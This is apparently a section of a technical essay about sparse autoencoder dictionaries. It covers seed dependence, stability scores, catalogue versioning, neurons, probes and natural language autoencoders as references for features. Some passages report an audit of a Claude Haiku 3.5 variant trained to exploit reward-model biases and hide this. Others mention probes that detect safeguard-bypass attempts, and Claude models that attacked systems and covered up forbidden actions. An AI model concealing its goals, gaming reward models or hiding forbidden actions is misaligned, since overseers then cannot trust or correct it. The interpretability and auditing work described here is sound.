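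Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs for Pythia 70M on two different collections of text to measure how much the dictionaries would still agree. With the same seed, the rank correlation of the latents' positions was close to 1.0 and the average cosine similarity was 0.8, both clearly higher than with different seeds. They think much of this agreement came from the shared seed, because the later latents had hardly moved from their starting values.

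Paulo and Belrose pointed out that the original Gemma Scope release used a single seed, which causes the same problem for comparisons between layers. Adjacent layers often represent a feature along similar directions. If latent 500 starts with the same random direction in both layers and lies close to such a feature, it may well learn that feature in both. A matching method will then find the pair easily. The pair can be real, but the high match rate is a poor guide to the rate that separately seeded SAEs would give.

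McDougall and colleagues used the effect deliberately when they reused the base models' SAEs for the chat models in Gemma Scope 2. Each latent in a chat dictionary came from the latent with the same number in the base dictionary, but researchers have to check on text whether it still represents the same feature.

McDougall and colleagues also used trained single-layer SAEs to initialize dictionaries that span several layers. After training, the decoder vectors still had fairly high cosine similarity to their starting values. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the single-layer latents were already close to the ones that work for the larger dictionary. Training may instead have settled on a nearby solution when it would have found a different one from random weights. A second run from random weights could distinguish between these explanations.

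### Agreement by convention and agreement as evidence

Teams need dictionaries to agree for two purposes. One is sharing names for features, which only requires everyone's dictionary to have the same entries. Using a common seed or a common set of cluster centers works well for this, and so does copying another team's dictionary. The other is learning whether a feature belongs to the model, which requires training runs that could have produced different dictionaries.

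A calculation with invented numbers shows why a match between two runs is weaker evidence when both start from the same weights. Suppose a latent has a 50% chance of representing a definite feature of the model rather than an arbitrary result of one run. If 90% of definite features and 10% of arbitrary ones have a match in an independent second run, a match raises the probability that the feature is definite to 90%. If both runs start from the same weights, arbitrary features might match 80% of the time. With the rate for definite features still at 90%, a match then raises the probability only to 53%.

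By this standard, pooling keeps the two purposes separate. Its reappearance rates are evidence about the model because they come from runs with different starting weights, and its finished dictionary is a convention that other teams can adopt. The evidence is limited because those runs use the same training text in the same order. Jedryszek and Crook describe a method, proposed by Marks and colleagues in 2024, that mixes the two purposes by training several SAEs in parallel and encouraging them to converge on similar features. Agreement among those SAEs is partly a result of that training, so a separately trained SAE would have to confirm it.

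Agreement between runs with different seeds does not always show that they found something the model has learned, because a training method can push every run toward the same dictionary. Ordered latents and weight penalties both do this to some degree. Researchers could measure this effect by applying each method to a language model with random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for ordinary SAEs. If a method raises agreement just as much in the random model as in the trained one, the gain comes from the method. If agreement rises mainly in the trained model, the method is probably helping runs find something that the model has learned.

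## Keeping a catalogue usable as dictionaries change

Researchers who only need common names for latents can use the same published dictionary instead of retraining one. Their names will then match, even though another seed would have produced other latents. Papers that cite Gemma Scope 2 latents by address rely on readers using the same dictionary.

### The case for one frozen release

A latent in a frozen dictionary is a fixed pair of vectors, so measurements of it stay valid, including which texts activate it, what steering with it does, and how the output changes without it. The Supreme Court latent in Paulo and Belrose's first Pythia run had no counterpart in the second, but it still fires on the same texts whenever somebody runs the first SAE. Chance helped determine whether the dictionary contained this latent, but anyone can reproduce results about it. Researchers can also correct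 its label without changing its address, and they don't have to pay for a second training run.

This defense works for claims about a direction in the model, such as the effect of steering with it, but not for claims about which latents the dictionary contains. Whether a model appears to have a separate feature for family relations, or to lack one for some other concept, may depend on which training run the publisher released.

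A frozen dictionary is also tied to one model. Neuronpedia listed Gemma 4 in autumn 2026, but feature addresses from Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 don't identify anything in the newer model. Freezing works best for a model that researchers study for many years, such as GPT-2 Small. But even for GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia lists two dictionary releases by Joseph Bloom and another by OpenAI.

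Better training methods are another reason to switch dictionaries. A Matryoshka dictionary is a good choice for a team that needs a "starts with S" latent with few exceptions, because it had far less absorption than an ordinary one. This reason to switch may arise less often in future, since McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less excited about basic research into new SAE designs.

Some teams cannot join the common release. A company that studies its own unreleased model has to train its own dictionary, and outsiders cannot test its latents. A team with a private dictionary for an open model can still publish individual vectors, or cite the closest latents in the public dictionary where good matches exist.

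Teams that share a dictionary also share its gaps. Suppose half of all training runs would produce a latent for some real feature. If ten teams each train their own dictionary, the chance that all ten lack the latent is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%. If they share one frozen dictionary, the chance is 50%, and ten reports that the latent is missing could be mistaken for independent confirmations when they all rest on one observation. With three independently trained dictionaries, the chance that all three lack the latent is 12.5%, so even a few extra runs help.

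Extra seeds do not fill gaps that come from the training text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Some of the AI agents auditing it had an SAE trained on generic text. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help the agents find the cause. In an earlier experiment, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included documents about the biases. Public dictionaries trained on general text could have similar gaps.

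### Extra seeds and stability scores

Gemma Scope 2 already includes dictionaries trained from several seeds, on a small scale. Most of the extra seeds are for dictionaries at four layers of each model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. Within each group of variants, they cover only one combination of width and sparsity. The residual-stream SAEs at these layers come in twelve combinations, so eleven have no second run to compare with. The single-layer SAEs and transcoders that Google trained for every layer have no extra seeds, but the cross-layer transcoders, which span all the layers of the two smallest models, have some.

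Anyone who uses the one covered combination can check whether a latent reappears before building on it. The result is only a rough guide to the other eleven, because agreement between runs varies with width and sparsity. A few runs also give only a coarse estimate of a latent's reappearance rate. With four extra runs, the chances would be:

| True reappearance rate | Match in all four runs | Match in none |
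|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 6% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 81% | under 0.1% |

Four runs would therefore be enough to identify most of the latents that hardly ever return, but not to reliably distinguish a latent that returns in 80% of runs from one that returns in 95%.

Storing a reappearance rate with each catalogue entry is still a proposal. Neuronpedia's description of its entries does not mention a stability score. To be useful, the rate would need to come with the number of runs, the matching rule and what differed between the runs. For example, an entry could read "match in 76 of 95 runs; decoder cosine at least 0.7; only the seed varied". If there are no extra runs, a publisher could estimate stability from a single dictionary, as Lim and colleagues did with some success on Pythia 70M, but should mark the figure as an estimate.

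Using such a score as a search filter could do harm, because rare latents tend to match less well between runs. Hiding every latent with a rate below 0.9 would probably hide many of the rare concepts that auditors look for. It makes more sense to check other dictionaries for a latent with a low rate than to discard it. Even a high rate is not evidence that a latent's label is right.

Song and colleagues recommend a simpler step: reporting one consistency score for each dictionary as standard, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. This advice is for researchers who develop SAE methods, run benchmarks or publish SAEs for others to use. They accept that longer training or a wider search of settings may be a better use of the budget in a single applied study, in which case the researchers should state the missing score as a limitation.

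The score requires at least two training runs, which doubles the training compute for a publisher that would otherwise do one. Comparing the dictionaries can also be slow. Song and colleagues needed a few hours to match 65,536 latents one-to-one, and the time grows with roughly the cube of the width. A million latents, 16 times as many, would take about 4,000 times as long, which is more than a year on the same machine. Nearest-neighbor matching would take only about 256 times as long for a million latents as for 65,536, and is easy to divide among processors. It is more practical for the widest Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, although the result would not be a PW-MCC.

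### Mapping tables and entries for regions

A mapping table would list each old address's counterpart in a new dictionary. Published tables for SAE catalogues are hard to find. For Paulo and Belrose's two Pythia runs, one row would link latent 1817 to latent 66, with a cosine of 0.97. Another would record that latent 12314, which is for Supreme Court citations, has no counterpart. Without rows for missing counterparts, readers could not tell a lost latent from one nobody had tried to match. A latent that splits would need several rows. Each match should also include a comparison of what the two latents do, since a high decoder cosine does not guarantee that they have the same effect.

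Gemma Scope 2 already includes some of the necessary work. Its chat dictionaries started from the base models' dictionaries, so the latent numbers give a first guess at the mapping between them. To avoid near-duplicates when combining single-layer SAEs into larger dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues started with the earliest layer, chose latents to keep, and excluded the most similar ones in later layers. They measured similarity by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector. They still list matching features across adjacent layers as an open problem.

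The number of tables grows quickly. Twelve dictionaries form 66 pairs, but linking each of the others to one central dictionary takes only 11 tables. A frozen release could play that role. The difficulty, as with a chain of matches, is that two latents can both match the same central latent without being very similar to each other. If each has a cosine of at least $c$ with the central latent, where $c$ is positive, their cosine with each other satisfies

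$$\cos(u,v)\ \ge\ 2c^2-1 .$$

When two latents are matched through a central dictionary, each must have a cosine of at least 0.92 with the central latent to guarantee a cosine of at least 0.7 between the two. A central dictionary would therefore need a much stricter threshold than usual, and fewer latents would have an entry in the tables.

When several latents represent a feature together, a catalogue could have an entry for the group. Neuronpedia's lists can already be used this way informally, but a list of latent addresses becomes outdated when its dictionary does.

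An entry for a whole region of activation space could survive a change of dictionary. This is also only a proposal. The entry would store a matrix $U$ whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one that span the region. For any decoder vector $v$, researchers could then calculate the share of its squared length that lies in the region:

$$\frac{\lVert U^{\top}v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

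The result is the same for every choice of perpendicular axes within the region, so two teams whose SAEs divide it differently could cite the same entry. An entry would be much more informative for the circle for days of the week, which needs only two directions, than for the region of GPT-2's unstable latents, which takes up more than half of the activation space.

### The comparison with genome databases

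Neuronpedia's founders compared their project with the shared databases of biology, and the human reference genome shows how such a resource can change and remain useful. The Genome Reference Consortium, which maintains it, released version GRCh37 in 2009 and GRCh38 in 2013. A well-known cancer mutation in the gene BRAF is at position 140,453,136 of chromosome 7 in the first version and 140,753,336 in the second. A program called liftOver converts positions between versions and lists any it cannot convert. Databases also give known variants identifiers that do not depend on position. SAE catalogues could likewise number their versions, publish conversion tables that include failures, and give features names that are separate from latent addresses. The reference genome also had inherited gaps. About 70% of its sequence came from a single donor, and around 8% of the genome was missing until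 another consortium published a complete sequence in 2022.

The analogy fails because genome versions describe DNA sequences that exist independently of the database. A program can usually find a stretch of DNA by its neighbors even after its position number has changed, but the latents in an ordinary SAE have no meaningful order, so they can't be found this way. Biologists can also settle a disagreement between two versions by sequencing more DNA, while interpretability researchers have no agreed list of a model's features to check two dictionaries against. Conversion between genome versions works for most positions, whereas a new SAE may lack counterparts for a quarter or more of the old latents. Versioned addresses would keep old claims traceable, but they would not make those claims apply to the new dictionary.

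### Neurons as entries

Some units do not depend on an SAE at all. They differ in what happens to a reference when researchers change the model:

| Reference | After fine-tuning | In a separately trained model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | The old SAE still runs, but may fit less well | The address does not apply |
| Neuron | Same position, though its role may change | The position means something else |
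| Example texts for a probe | Researchers can fit the probe again | Researchers can fit a new probe |
| Text description of an activation | Still readable, but needs checking | Can suggest what to look for |

Neurons have the simplest identifiers, because their numbering does not depend on a dictionary's width or seed. Neuronpedia holds 8.6 million neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses this numbering to compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model directly with the same neuron in the original. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that fine-tuning had introduced.

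In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread much of the evidence for the usual objection, that most neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one famous neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata argues that it detects the pointed shapes they share. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. With newer AI tools, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons are estimated to have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

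Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports. This matters for a catalogue because a label general enough to cover everything a neuron does may be too vague to predict when the neuron will fire.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. Each neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote one of the Gospels. An existing automatic label, based on when the neuron fires, does not mention John, so a useful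 catalogue entry would have to describe the neuron's output too.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, since a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe these as separate modes, as in a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Their public atlas of neurons could also serve as a common reference, and its entries can in principle record several modes under one address.

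Neurons still require many more entries than SAE latents to explain one token. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. If the same proportion were removed in GPT-2 XL, which has 6,400 neurons per layer, about 500 would remain active in each layer, compared with a target of 10 to 150 latents in a Gemma Scope 2 SAE. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it shows why neurons' stable addresses don't by themselves make explanations short.

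Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neuron numbers also cannot serve as common names across separately trained models, because individual neurons in those models correspond only slightly more than chance.

### Probes and shared test sets

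A probe starts from a concept that researchers choose in advance. In the simplest version, described in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, they collect activations while a model processes texts about cats and average them to get a direction for cats. Subtracting the average for other texts removes what all texts have in common:

$$w=\bar{x}_{\text{cat}}-\bar{x}_{\text{other}}$$

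This calculation uses no random starting weights, so two teams with the same model, layer and texts get the same direction. Many trained probes are nearly as reproducible. For example, logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has a single best solution, whatever weights training starts from.

Researchers can reuse a probe's labeled texts to make a new probe for Gemma 4 or any other model. An SAE catalogue could similarly store a test set for each important latent, with texts on which it should fire and texts on which it should not. After retraining the SAE, a team could run the test set through the new version and look for the latent, or group of latents, that best separates the two kinds of text.

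Probes are also cheap to run. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Google DeepMind use them as a first check for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, at a cost orders of magnitude lower than having a language model read everything. But a probe cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, and its direction can change with the example texts used to train it. Two teams with separate datasets for "deception" may therefore find different directions even though neither used an SAE.

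### Descriptions without a fixed list

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces numbered latents with ordinary text. One language model, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a description of it. A second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation comes from.

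Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on text summaries, because otherwise the descriptions were nonsense. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that allowed more accurate reconstruction. Explained variance rose from about 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8.

An NLA's descriptions can name concepts for which an SAE has no latent. In the audit of the altered Claude Haiku 3.5, agents with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's behavior without access to its training data. The NLA's own training text did not include the documents about reward-model bias, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, which had already learned from those documents. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

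Text is a poor identifier, though, because the verbalizer's output is partly random and two runs on the same activation can give different descriptions. A researcher who wants to count how often a feature appears must first decide which descriptions mean the same thing. A precise citation would need to give the NLA version and the model, layer, input text and token that produced the activation. Researchers could share a collection of such activations as a common reference, even if later NLAs described them differently.

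The descriptions also contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighboring tokens. Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, they replaced mentions of a rabbit, and related words, with ones about a mouse. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two. Strong enough steering changed the model's planned rhyme about half the time.

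Anthropic's interpretability team is now putting more effort into practical tools of this kind. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses these translations in its monitoring but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

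Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved from ambitious reverse-engineering toward practical problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025.

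An investigation of one incident needs a tool that works on the model in question more than it needs a complete and permanent list of features. Groups that study the same open model still benefit from shared feature identifiers. If large companies train fewer dictionaries, these groups may have to rely on existing releases for longer, and versions of those releases trained with additional seeds would become more valuable. Outsiders could train more SAEs for Gemma 3, but they could not vary only the seed, because Google has not published the pretraining text it used.
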